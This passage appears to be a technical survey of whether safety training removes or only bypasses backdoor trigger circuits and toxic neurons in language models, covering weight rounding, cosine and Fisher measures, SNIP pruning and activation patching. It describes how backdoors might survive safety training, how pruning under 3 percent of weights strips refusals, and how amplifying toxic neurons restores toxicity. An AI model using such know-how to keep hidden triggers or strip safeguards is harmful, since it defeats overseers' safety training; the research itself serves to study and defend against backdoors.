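Zhu and colleagues also trained only half of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tried the half that contributes most to each matrix's strongest directions, then the other half. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four math tests was 53.8 percent with the first half and 55.4 percent with the second, compared with 57.4 percent when all the weights were trained. This fits their theory, but the difference between the halves is small. The first half probably also contains larger weights, so rounding would hide more of its updates. Comparing weights of the same size would better separate a bias in training from the effect of rounding.

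Two training runs may change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each pair trained separately from the same starting model, and found that the two models' changes were close to perpendicular in nearly every layer. A safety run could therefore change many of the same weights as the training that planted a backdoor without doing much to reverse that training.

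### Comparing checkpoints of a backdoored model

Suppose a researcher knows which weights belong to a trigger circuit and finds that a far smaller share of them changed during safety training than of the model's other weights. This would fit the low-gradient claim, but it could also result from a difference in weight size. For example, suppose every weight in the trigger circuit is 0.05, every weight in a comparison component is 0.01, and training applies the same update of 0.00005 to each. In bf16, all the comparison weights change and none of the trigger weights do.

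This is a realistic concern for backdoors because, in several of the image classifiers described earlier, the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have large weights. If trigger circuits in language models are similar, they will look less affected by training than they are. A comparison should therefore match weights by size as well as layer, and use the 32-bit master weights if they are available.

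Different components can also look unchanged for different reasons. Wu and colleagues found few changes in the token embedding table or the normalization layers after reinforcement learning. The embedding rows for tokens that did not appear in training may have received no gradient, while rounding is the more likely reason in the normalization layers. The checkpoints look much the same in both cases, so only measuring the gradient during training can distinguish them.

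Bitwise comparison is more useful for the intact-function claim. If every weight in a trigger circuit has the same stored value before and after training, and the model runs on those stored values, the circuit will respond to any given input exactly as before. Hidden movement in the master copy does not affect the released model. For a weight that started at its bf16 value and still rounds to it, that movement is at most about 0.4 percent of the weight's size. But training may have changed the layers around the circuit, and a complete match is unlikely for a circuit of any substantial size because changes are spread widely through the model.

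None of these studies examined the removal of a backdoor. Most of the models were trained on math, code or general preferences, so safety-specific preference training needs to be measured separately. The high share of unchanged weights may not carry over to supervised safety training either. Supervised training with a higher learning rate and responses unlike the model's own would probably change most of a trigger circuit's stored weights, whether or not the backdoor survived.

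## Small weight changes when preference training reduces toxicity

One experiment with DPO strongly influenced the idea that safety training leaves harmful mechanisms in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They found that the weights most associated with toxicity had hardly changed. Later work on newer models has cast doubt on how much those weights mattered.

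### Locating toxicity in the MLP layers

Alongside its attention heads, each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, the running state that every layer reads from and adds to. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to that state. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by the activation $m_i$, to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 of these neurons each.

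Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the toxic value vectors. The probe is a simple classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's final-layer state, and it classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction in the residual stream, and the researchers picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The top vectors promoted curse words, insults or sexual terms.

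The researchers then ran the model on 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text and used an automated tool to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Subtracting a scaled copy of a single toxic value vector from the final state lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305. This shows that the vector's direction affects toxicity, but subtracting it is a stronger intervention than silencing the neuron, because it pushes the model away from toxic words even when the neuron is inactive.

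### What DPO changed

For the DPO data, Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred response was the model's own continuation, and the dispreferred one was a toxic continuation that they produced by steering the model with the probe. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

Every parameter in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The average "norm difference" was below 0.00001, except in the output layer, where it was below 0.001. The researchers concluded that the toxic vectors "do not change". But the toxic neurons activated less on the test prompts after training. Their keys had barely moved, so the drop came mainly from a change in the residual stream that reached them.

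Lee and colleagues traced that change to many small shifts in earlier layers, and idle neurons played a large part. GPT-2 uses GELU, so an idle neuron outputs a small negative number instead of zero. In the layers leading up to layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the change in the residual stream. A negative activation reverses these shifts, so they push the residual stream in the direction of that change.

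A rough calculation shows how small weight changes can add up. Suppose 20,000 idle neurons each have an activation of −0.05 and a value vector of length 1, and training moves every value vector by 0.001, or 0.1 percent of its length, in the same direction. Together, these shifts change the residual stream by 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1, as much as one fully active neuron would.

In GPT-2, neurons that were nominally idle on the toxic prompts accounted for much of the safety change. This matters for the locality argument, which assumes that training skips idle components.

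Llama-2-7B, the other model in the study, did not show this pattern. Its MLPs are gated, so each activation is the product of a gate and a second, linear term. DPO lowered both factors for the toxic neurons but again hardly changed the toxic value vectors.

### Turning the toxicity back on

If the toxic vectors are still there, reactivating them should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues took the seven GPT-2 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original 0.453, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

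In Llama-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. Forcing the gates of eight toxic neurons to 1 raised the score to 0.217, and tripling the linear term raised it to 0.244. These interventions restored only 36 and 48 percent, respectively, of the toxicity that DPO had removed.

Lee and colleagues explain the GPT-2 result by saying that larger keys widen the region of inputs that activate the toxic neurons. They define that region as all inputs for which $\sigma(k_i \cdot x)$ is positive, and multiplying $k_i$ by ten does not change that sign. (The formula omits GPT-2's bias terms, and with them scaling could widen the region somewhat.) Scaling certainly amplifies neurons that still fire weakly. If $k_i \cdot x$ is 0.1, GELU gives 0.054. Multiplying $k_i$ by ten raises the input to 1, and GELU then gives 0.841, almost 16 times as much.

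The experiment shows that strongly activating a few surviving neurons can make the model toxic. It does not establish that DPO reduced toxicity by reducing those neurons' activation.

### Why a cosine near 1 is a weak test

For a component with weights $\theta$ before training and $\theta'$ after it, the cosine similarity $c$ and the relative displacement $r$ are

$$c = \frac{\theta \cdot \theta'}{\|\theta\|\,\|\theta'\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|\theta' - \theta\|}{\|\theta\|}.$$

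If training rotates a weight vector without changing its length, the relative displacement $r$ and the cosine similarity $c$ satisfy $r = \sqrt{2(1 - c)}$. A cosine of 0.9999 corresponds to a displacement of 1.4 percent, 0.999 to 4.5 percent and 0.99 to 14 percent. A cosine threshold of 0.99 therefore allows quite large changes.

Cosine similarity also ignores length. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven key vectors by ten, they restored all the toxicity that DPO had removed. Each vector moved by nine times its original length, but its cosine similarity to the original was exactly 1.

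Even without a change in length, a modest rotation can switch a detector off. Take a neuron with a key $k$ of length 1 and an input $x$ of length 20, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. That is a clear match in a space of 1,024 dimensions, where unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The neuron's input is $k \cdot x = 1 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 2$, and GELU turns it into an activation of 1.95. Now let training move the key by 0.1 directly against $x$:

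$$k' = k - 0.1\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad k' \cdot x = 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = 0.$$

The key has moved by 10 percent of its length, and its cosine similarity with the old key is 0.995. The neuron therefore counts as unchanged by the 0.99 criterion, even though its activation on the input is now 0.

A displacement in absolute units is no easier to interpret. "Norm difference" could mean the length of the difference between two weight vectors, the difference between their lengths, or an average per weight. Under the first reading, a norm difference of 0.00001 would be surprisingly small. A later replication on the same kind of data used a learning rate of 0.00001 with RMSprop, which, like Adam, rescales each gradient by its recent size. One ordinary step with these settings moves a vector of 1,024 weights by about 0.0003. Reporting each vector's relative displacement along with the cosine avoids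 this ambiguity.

### Most of the reduction came from other neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a replication using GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether lowering the activation of toxic neurons explains DPO's effect. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is a co-author. The researchers used activation patching, setting chosen neurons in the model before DPO to their average activation after DPO and measuring how far toxicity fell. If DPO works by lowering the activation of toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect.

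Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe reproduced only 24 percent of preference training's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and 2.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Patching a smaller set, containing only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, reproduced between 0.4 and 20 percent.

The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small activation shifts throughout the MLPs. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction, while the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the average activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away from it.

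The table shows how much of DPO's effect each patch reproduces, calculated from the paper's toxicity scores. Each of the last three rows adds a group to the row above.

| Patched neurons | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toxic, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
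| Plus toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

(The paper gives two toxicity scores for Mistral after DPO, 0.191 and 0.221. The table uses the first, as the paper's own percentages do.)

The last row is less impressive than it looks, since the four groups together contain more than half of all MLP neurons and the researchers selected them because DPO had shifted them away from toxicity. The patch probably outperforms DPO sometimes because it leaves out the neurons that shifted toward toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853, which confirms that the direction of the shifts matters.

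The percentages are also not separate shares of the effect. In Mistral, the first group has about 71,000 neurons but reproduces 2 percent of the effect, far less than the 256 most toxic neurons alone. The estimate for toxic neurons also depends on the method. In two earlier versions of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports 31.8 percent from ablating the neurons, and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* reports 4.9 percent from measuring projections onto a probe. All these figures are well below half, so the main conclusion does not depend on which is best.

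Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the toxicity probe, with coefficients of 0.001 to 0.004. DPO does not seem to have preferentially suppressed or spared the toxic neurons.

To test whether small shifts are enough to reduce toxicity, the researchers changed activations directly, with no training. They adjusted 55 percent of the neurons, about 250,000, by 1 percent each in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as after DPO. The edited model predicted ordinary text better than the DPO model did, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real continuations. Small shifts can evidently reduce toxicity a lot when they are coordinated across many neurons.

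Later papers also found that amplifying toxic vectors changes toxicity more than suppressing them does. In *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), amplifying the vectors raised toxicity rapidly, while suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), removing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3, a newer model family. The paper attributes these small drops to combinations of the remaining vectors, which can still produce toxic content. The toxic vectors are therefore sufficient to cause toxicity but mostly unnecessary for it, like one of the two redundant detectors in the small network.

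*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the original account as evidence that DPO bypasses toxic vectors without removing them. The newer results are compatible with that claim, but they undermine the assumption that these vectors are the mechanism behind toxic output, and that the mechanism must be intact if the vectors are.

### A small change that acts on unsafe inputs

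A weight change can also have a large effect because it is selective. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with content, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmful with "bomb" but not with "bicycle". Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special null token.

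The researchers examined the change in an MLP's first weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$, in the last two layers. $\Delta W$ produced large outputs for unsafe inputs and almost none for safe ones. These outputs lay mostly in directions that $W_{\text{before}}$ could barely produce. Training thus added a new component to the activations of unsafe inputs that distinguished them from safe inputs, whose activations changed little. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method.

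Such a change may hardly affect the measures above. For example, a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs that preserves the length of every input has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Adding a change of norm 1 that responds to a single input direction and writes to an output direction the old matrix never uses gives a relative displacement of 3.2 percent and a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Yet for an input along that one direction, the new part of the output is as large as the old part.

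Jain and colleagues also found that adding more than the full $\Delta W$ made the model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, while preserving its performance on safe inputs. They found similar clusters of safe and unsafe activations in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For these models, they compared the pretrained versions with the released chat versions, so the differences also include everything else learned in chat training.

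### Toxic text was in the training data

In one important respect, the toxicity experiments are a poor model of a hidden trigger. The DPO prompts were ordinary Wikipedia sentences, but the dispreferred responses were toxic, and the model had to process those responses to compute the loss. The gradient on a neuron's value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t m_i(t)\, g(t),$$

where $t$ runs over positions in the text and $g(t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output at that position. A toxic neuron that is active on a toxic response will normally receive a gradient from it, probably a larger one than an idle neuron gets. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured this gradient, but the zero-gradient claim is very unlikely to hold for these neurons.

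The toxic vectors hardly changed, even though the training data created direct pressure to change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's built-in penalty for departing from the original model's predictions spreads small changes across all the weights. The DPO loss also doesn't specify which weights should change. Its weight $w$ shrinks once the model favors the non-toxic response, so the toxic vectors receive less gradient once changes to other neurons have produced that preference.

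If a trigger never appears in the safety data, even that initial pressure is missing. Changes elsewhere could still divert the residual stream away from the trigger circuit, as they did from GPT-2's toxic neurons, but the loss would not reward this. Jain and colleagues' jailbreaks are a closer comparison. One type used a task token that was absent from the safety data but meant the same as a token that was present. When these attacks succeeded, the model's internal activations resembled those for safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. A triggered prompt could avoid the effect of a safety change in the same way, whether or not the trigger circuit had received any gradient.

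## Fisher information and the weights that matter for safety

The same small change in parameters can switch off a detector in one part of a network and have no effect in another. Researchers can use Fisher information to weight each parameter's change by its effect on the model's outputs. They also use it, along with similar scores, to look for the weights that safe behavior depends on. The results depend heavily on the inputs and labels they choose.

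### From weight changes to output changes

For a single parameter $\theta_i$, the Fisher information is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

To estimate a parameter's Fisher information, a researcher gives the model an input $x_n$ and samples an output $y$ from the model's own distribution. The researcher then computes how fast the log-probability of that output changes with the parameter, squares the result and averages over many inputs.

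The full Fisher matrix also has an entry for every pair of parameters, equal to the average product of their two derivatives. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5×10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore usually keep only the diagonal, the $F_i$ values, or compute the matrix for one block of weights at a time.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the Fisher matrix is the second derivative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output distribution and that of a slightly altered model. For a small displacement $\Delta$, this gives

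$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2,$$

where the last step keeps only the diagonal. Summing over one component's parameters gives that component's Fisher-weighted displacement, roughly how much its own movement changed the outputs.

This quantity also avoids the scaling problem that affected the gradient norms of attention heads. If someone makes a weight matrix ten times larger and compensates elsewhere, an equivalent change to the matrix is also ten times larger, so its square is a hundred times larger. Each $F_i$ is a hundred times smaller, so the product of $F_i$ and the squared change stays the same.

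The small ReLU network shows how much the choice of inputs matters. If we treat its score $z$ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, then $F_i$ on a single prompt is $(\partial z/\partial \theta_i)^2$.

| Parameter | Fisher information, untriggered prompt | Fisher information, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $w$ | 0 | 9 |
| $\beta$ | 0 | 9 |

If training raises $w$ by 0.1, the triggered score rises from 4 to 4.3, and the output distribution changes by ½ × 9 × 0.1² = 0.045. Raising $u_1$ by 0.1 changes the distribution by only 0.005. On the untriggered prompt, changing $w$ has no effect on the output distribution.

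A Fisher score computed without the trigger therefore cannot be used to find the trigger circuit. In this network, $w$ ties for the least important parameter on the untriggered prompt and for the most important on the triggered one. Searching for low scores would not help either, because a parameter that does nothing on any input also scores zero. The many dead neurons in the largest OPT model would look the same as a dormant backdoor.

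Even with the right inputs, the diagonal formula can give the wrong cost. If $w$ and $\beta$ both rise by 0.1, the detector's input on the triggered prompt does not change, so the true cost is zero, but the formula gives 0.09. If $w$ rises by 0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 0.1, the true cost is 0.18, and the formula still gives 0.09. The full matrix gives the correct cost in both cases because it includes the off-diagonal entry for $w$ and $\beta$, which is −9.

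The approximation also fails for large displacements. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to −0.5 makes the detector fire on untriggered prompts and raises their score from 1 to 2.5. The output distribution changes by 1.125, although the Fisher information for $\beta$ on those prompts was zero.

### Labels from the model or from the data

Many papers that report Fisher information compute something else, the *empirical* Fisher:

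$$\tilde F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The only difference is that $y_n$ is now the label in the dataset, not an output sampled from the model. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, warned that the two versions differ in "subtle but very important ways". The terminology is also confusing because some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the version with labels from the model.

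For a model trained on squared error, Kunstner and colleagues show that each example's contribution to the empirical Fisher includes the square of its residual, the gap between prediction and label, as a factor. The empirical Fisher therefore goes to zero as the model fits the data better, even if the outputs remain just as sensitive to the parameters. In the small network, where the target for untriggered prompts is 0, the empirical Fisher for $u_1$ starts at 1. When training has lowered the score to 0.01, the empirical Fisher has fallen to 0.0001, but the true Fisher is still 1. Gradients vanish in the saturated image classifiers for the same reason.

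When a model outputs probabilities, the true Fisher also shrinks as the model becomes more certain, but more slowly than the empirical Fisher. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and a single raw score determines its probability of refusing, $p$. The true Fisher for that score is $p(1-p)$, while the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$ if every label is a refusal.

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher with refusals as labels |
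|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The last row resembles a backdoored model that almost always complies when it sees the trigger. Using refusals as labels there makes the raw score overstate influence by a factor of about 100.

The empirical Fisher, summed over a component's parameters, is the average squared gradient norm of individual examples. A low empirical Fisher on the safety data therefore largely repeats the gradient measurement and is not independent support for the low-gradient claim. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the name may be "a fateful historical misnomer". They accept that the empirical and true Fisher converge when the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data to learn it, but consider this unlikely in practice. Sampling one label per input from the model instead gives an unbiased estimate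 of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

### Using Fisher information to protect old skills

The best-known use of Fisher information in continued training is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed so that a network could learn a second task without losing the first. After training on task $A$, they compute each parameter's Fisher information on that task's data. Training on task $B$ then minimizes

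$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

where $\theta^*_A$ holds the parameters after task $A$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect them. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Fisher-weighted displacement, so parameters that matter little for task $A$ can move freely.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that treated all weights equally reduced forgetting but restricted the weights too much for the network to learn the new task. With the Fisher-weighted penalty, the network learned the new task and remembered the earlier ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method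 greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether a low Fisher score means that a weight is unimportant. They added random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise that mostly avoided weights with high Fisher scores did less damage than noise spread evenly over all weights. But noise confined to directions in which the Fisher estimate predicted no effect did as much damage as the noise that mostly avoided high-scoring weights. They concluded that they had been overconfident about some parameters being unimportant.

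A backdoor adds to this problem because its parameters can matter a great deal on inputs left out of the Fisher estimate. If a developer protects a model's ordinary skills with a Fisher penalty computed on ordinary data, the penalty leaves a separate trigger circuit free to change. The circuit will change only if the new training data produce a gradient there.

The same paper compares the Fisher matrices of two tasks to see whether they rely on the same weights. For two very similar tasks, the matrices overlapped throughout the network. When the researchers shuffled most of the image, the overlap was small in the early layers but remained large near the output. Comparing triggered and untriggered prompts this way would test whether a trigger circuit shares parameters with ordinary processing. It would not show whether safety training weakens the circuit, because squaring the derivatives removes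 their signs.

### Removing backdoors with a Fisher score from clean data

Karim and colleagues, in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, use Fisher information to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They fine-tune an image classifier on clean images and add two penalties to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \eta_F \sum_i \tilde F_i(\theta) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2.$$

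The first penalty is the total Fisher information, which pushes the model towards a region where small weight changes matter less. The second is the elastic weight consolidation penalty, where $\bar\theta$ denotes the backdoored model's weights and $\bar F$ its Fisher information on clean images. Both penalties use the empirical Fisher information, which is computed with the dataset's labels.

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered attack success by an average of 95.9 percentage points across 14 attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The next table gives averages for the eight attacks on which Karim and colleagues tested each penalty separately. The fast version trains only the singular values of each weight matrix, which scale the patterns that add up to the matrix.

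| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Fast version, both penalties | 1.5% | 89.6% |
| Fast version, without the total-Fisher penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| Fast version, without the displacement penalty | 1.4% | 86.9% |
| All weights trained, both penalties | 1.8% | 89.1% |

As its design would suggest, the displacement penalty preserved clean accuracy and had almost no effect on the backdoor. The total-Fisher penalty helped remove the backdoor, but attack success was already below 5 percent without it.

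Much of the backdoor removal may come from fine-tuning on clean images. After plain fine-tuning, the model correctly classified 81 percent of images with the Blended trigger, so the attack could have succeeded on at most 19 percent. The full method raised the share classified correctly to 86 percent. Plain fine-tuning removed far less of the Blended backdoor in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' experiments, so its effect appears to depend heavily on the training setup.

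This method would not work on the small ReLU network. The clean loss gives the trigger parameters no gradient, and neither penalty would move them, because their Fisher information on clean input is zero and stays zero after small changes. The method's success on real classifiers, including the version that trains every weight, suggests that those classifiers also use the parameters behind their backdoors when processing clean images.

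An earlier paper, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which produces larger steps in directions that matter less for clean data. It trains only the last layer, where the matrix is small enough to invert. This rescaling can enlarge a weak gradient, but it cannot create one where clean images give none.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

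Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama-2 chat models. Their main score was not Fisher information but SNIP, which they average over a set of prompts and responses:

$$I_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight $W_{ij}$ were set to zero. The researchers computed it separately on harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high on the first set but not on the second.

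Removing fewer than 3 percent of the weights in this way eliminated most refusals, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, down from 58 percent. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, regardless of their other uses, lowered accuracy to about 35 percent. The comparison with ordinary instructions was therefore needed to separate refusal from general ability. A search for a trigger circuit could use the same method with triggered and untriggered prompts, but only if the researcher already knew the trigger.

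Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would keep the model safe while they fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. This helped only when they froze about half of the weights or more and the fine-tuning was very brief. With more training, the model lost most of its safety even with about two-thirds of its weights frozen.

A backdoor could disappear in the same way even if fine-tuning left its trigger circuit's weights unchanged. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a pathway, and a change like the one to the shared gain in the small network could have the same effect.

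The experiment also nearly reverses the setup of the locality argument, since the conditional behavior is refusal and its condition is a harmful request. The fine-tuning data contained only harmless instructions, so the locality argument would predict that refusal survives, yet the model largely lost it. One difference is that a harmful request is a much broader condition than a rare word. Harmless examples also train the model to start answering immediately, which competes directly with refusing. A backdoor with a narrow trigger could therefore survive fine-tuning better than refusal did.

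Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, report a more favorable result from restricting which weights train. (This is a different team from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who studied the first response tokens.) Their score replaces the loss with $S$, the probability that a separate judge model rates the responses to harmful requests as safe:

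$$\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ stands for how far the parameter is likely to move in fine-tuning.

To compare scores, the researchers added random noise to the top 1 percent of weights, ranked by each score, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 15.3 percent to 59.1 percent with their score, 37.6 percent with SNIP and 15.6 percent with randomly chosen weights. SNIP therefore missed many influential weights, and a better score might also make freezing weights more effective. Qi, Wu and colleagues report that safety fell by no more than 1 percent over 1,000 training steps when they trained only weights with little influence on safety.

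This is consistent with the earlier result, because freezing the top-ranked weights still lets training change many others that affect refusal. Training only the least influential weights limits the damage by keeping all the more influential ones fixed. Comparable evidence for a trigger circuit would have to cover every weight that affects the triggered behavior, not only the most important ones.

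### Measuring Fisher information before and after safety training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the empirical Fisher before and after safety training. They computed a separate matrix for each block of weights in each layer, using harmful requests with refusals as the labels. Their main measure was the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is its value in the most sensitive direction. After safety training, this eigenvalue was about a hundred times lower in most layers. They interpret the drop as a sign that safety training made the model's safe behavior less sensitive to weight changes.

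Much of the drop could come from the trained model fitting the test data better. The 100 test requests came from the same dataset that the researchers used for safety training, so the trained model should predict those refusals well. In the two-outcome example above, raising the probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the empirical Fisher a hundredfold but the true Fisher only about fivefold. Repeating the measurement with responses sampled from each model would show how much the true Fisher changed.

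A worse fit to the refusals would tend to raise the largest eigenvalue everywhere, so it does not easily explain a second finding. After a short round of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one MLP matrix of the last layer but continued to fall in the middle layers. On science questions, used as a comparison, the last layer's value rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last steps between detecting a harmful request and refusing it.

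Qi, Wu and colleagues instead found many of the most important safety weights in the middle layers of similar models, particularly in the attention value matrices. The two studies use different labels and scores, so both could be right. Researchers who claim that safety training spared "the safety weights" or "the trigger weights" therefore need to specify how they identified those weights.

Guo and colleagues also tested an explanation based on gradient direction. They fine-tuned a model on the harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those from harmful training data. This usually reduced the damage, but the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The interference formula predicts the effect of a single small step, and these results suggest that gradients at the start of training do not reliably predict the effect of the whole run.

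Other recent work uses the empirical Fisher to decide which directions to protect during fine-tuning. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses Fisher information to identify the parameters most sensitive to safety behavior. *SafeAnchor* (2026) works with a small set of added weights and keeps the directions that account for 90 percent of the total Fisher information. It acknowledges that the empirical Fisher is biased and reports that the results hold for different numbers of calibration examples. That check addresses sampling noise, but more examples would not remove the bias that comes from using the dataset's labels.

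Guo and colleagues found that after a short round of harmless fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals, training on ten safety examples brought the share of successful harmful requests back to zero. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, without changing any weights. Guo and colleagues take both results as evidence that the model's internal representation of harmful requests had survived. The result with the opening phrase is weak evidence, because base models also readily continue a refusal. Recovery from ten examples is better evidence, although refusal may simply be easy to relearn.

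## Activation patching before and after fine-tuning

Establishing that a circuit's function is intact after fine-tuning requires measuring what the circuit causes when the model runs. Activation patching measures this, whereas gradient norms, displacement and Fisher information do not. There are two ways to use patching to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

### Two procedures

The simpler procedure runs the same patching experiment in both models.

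1. In the model from before safety training, patch each component of the trigger circuit from a triggered run into a matching untriggered run, and record how far the harmful score rises.
2. Do the same in the model from after safety training, with the same prompts.
3. Compare the two effects for each component.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of patching in a single model, which switches from English to French after a trigger sequence. The untriggered run uses the same text, but with the trigger's embeddings replaced by noise.

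As in the small network, if patching a component has an equally large effect before and after fine-tuning, this suggests that the component still works. A smaller effect after fine-tuning does not show where the change is.

Cross-model patching keeps the prompt the same and changes the model instead.

1. Run both models on the same triggered prompt and save their activations.
2. Run the safety-trained model again with one component's activation copied in from the original model.
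3. Run the original model again with that component's activation copied in from the safety-trained model.
4. Measure the triggered behavior in both hybrids.

If safety training changed only the layers after the component, the original model still shows the behavior with the copied activation, and the safety-trained model still lacks it. If the change is in the component or before it, the original model loses the behavior and the safety-trained model regains it. This comparison works only if the two models represent information in similar ways, which is plausible when one is a fine-tuned version of the other.

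### The same attention heads before and after

The term "cross-model patching" comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a language model from 2023. Each prompt lists seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

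The researchers used path patching, which replaces an activation only along one connection between components, to look for the circuit. After they dropped heads that contributed less than 1 percent, 72 attention heads remained in four groups. Some heads compute the position of the correct box in the list, others pass the position on, and the largest group uses it to retrieve the object.

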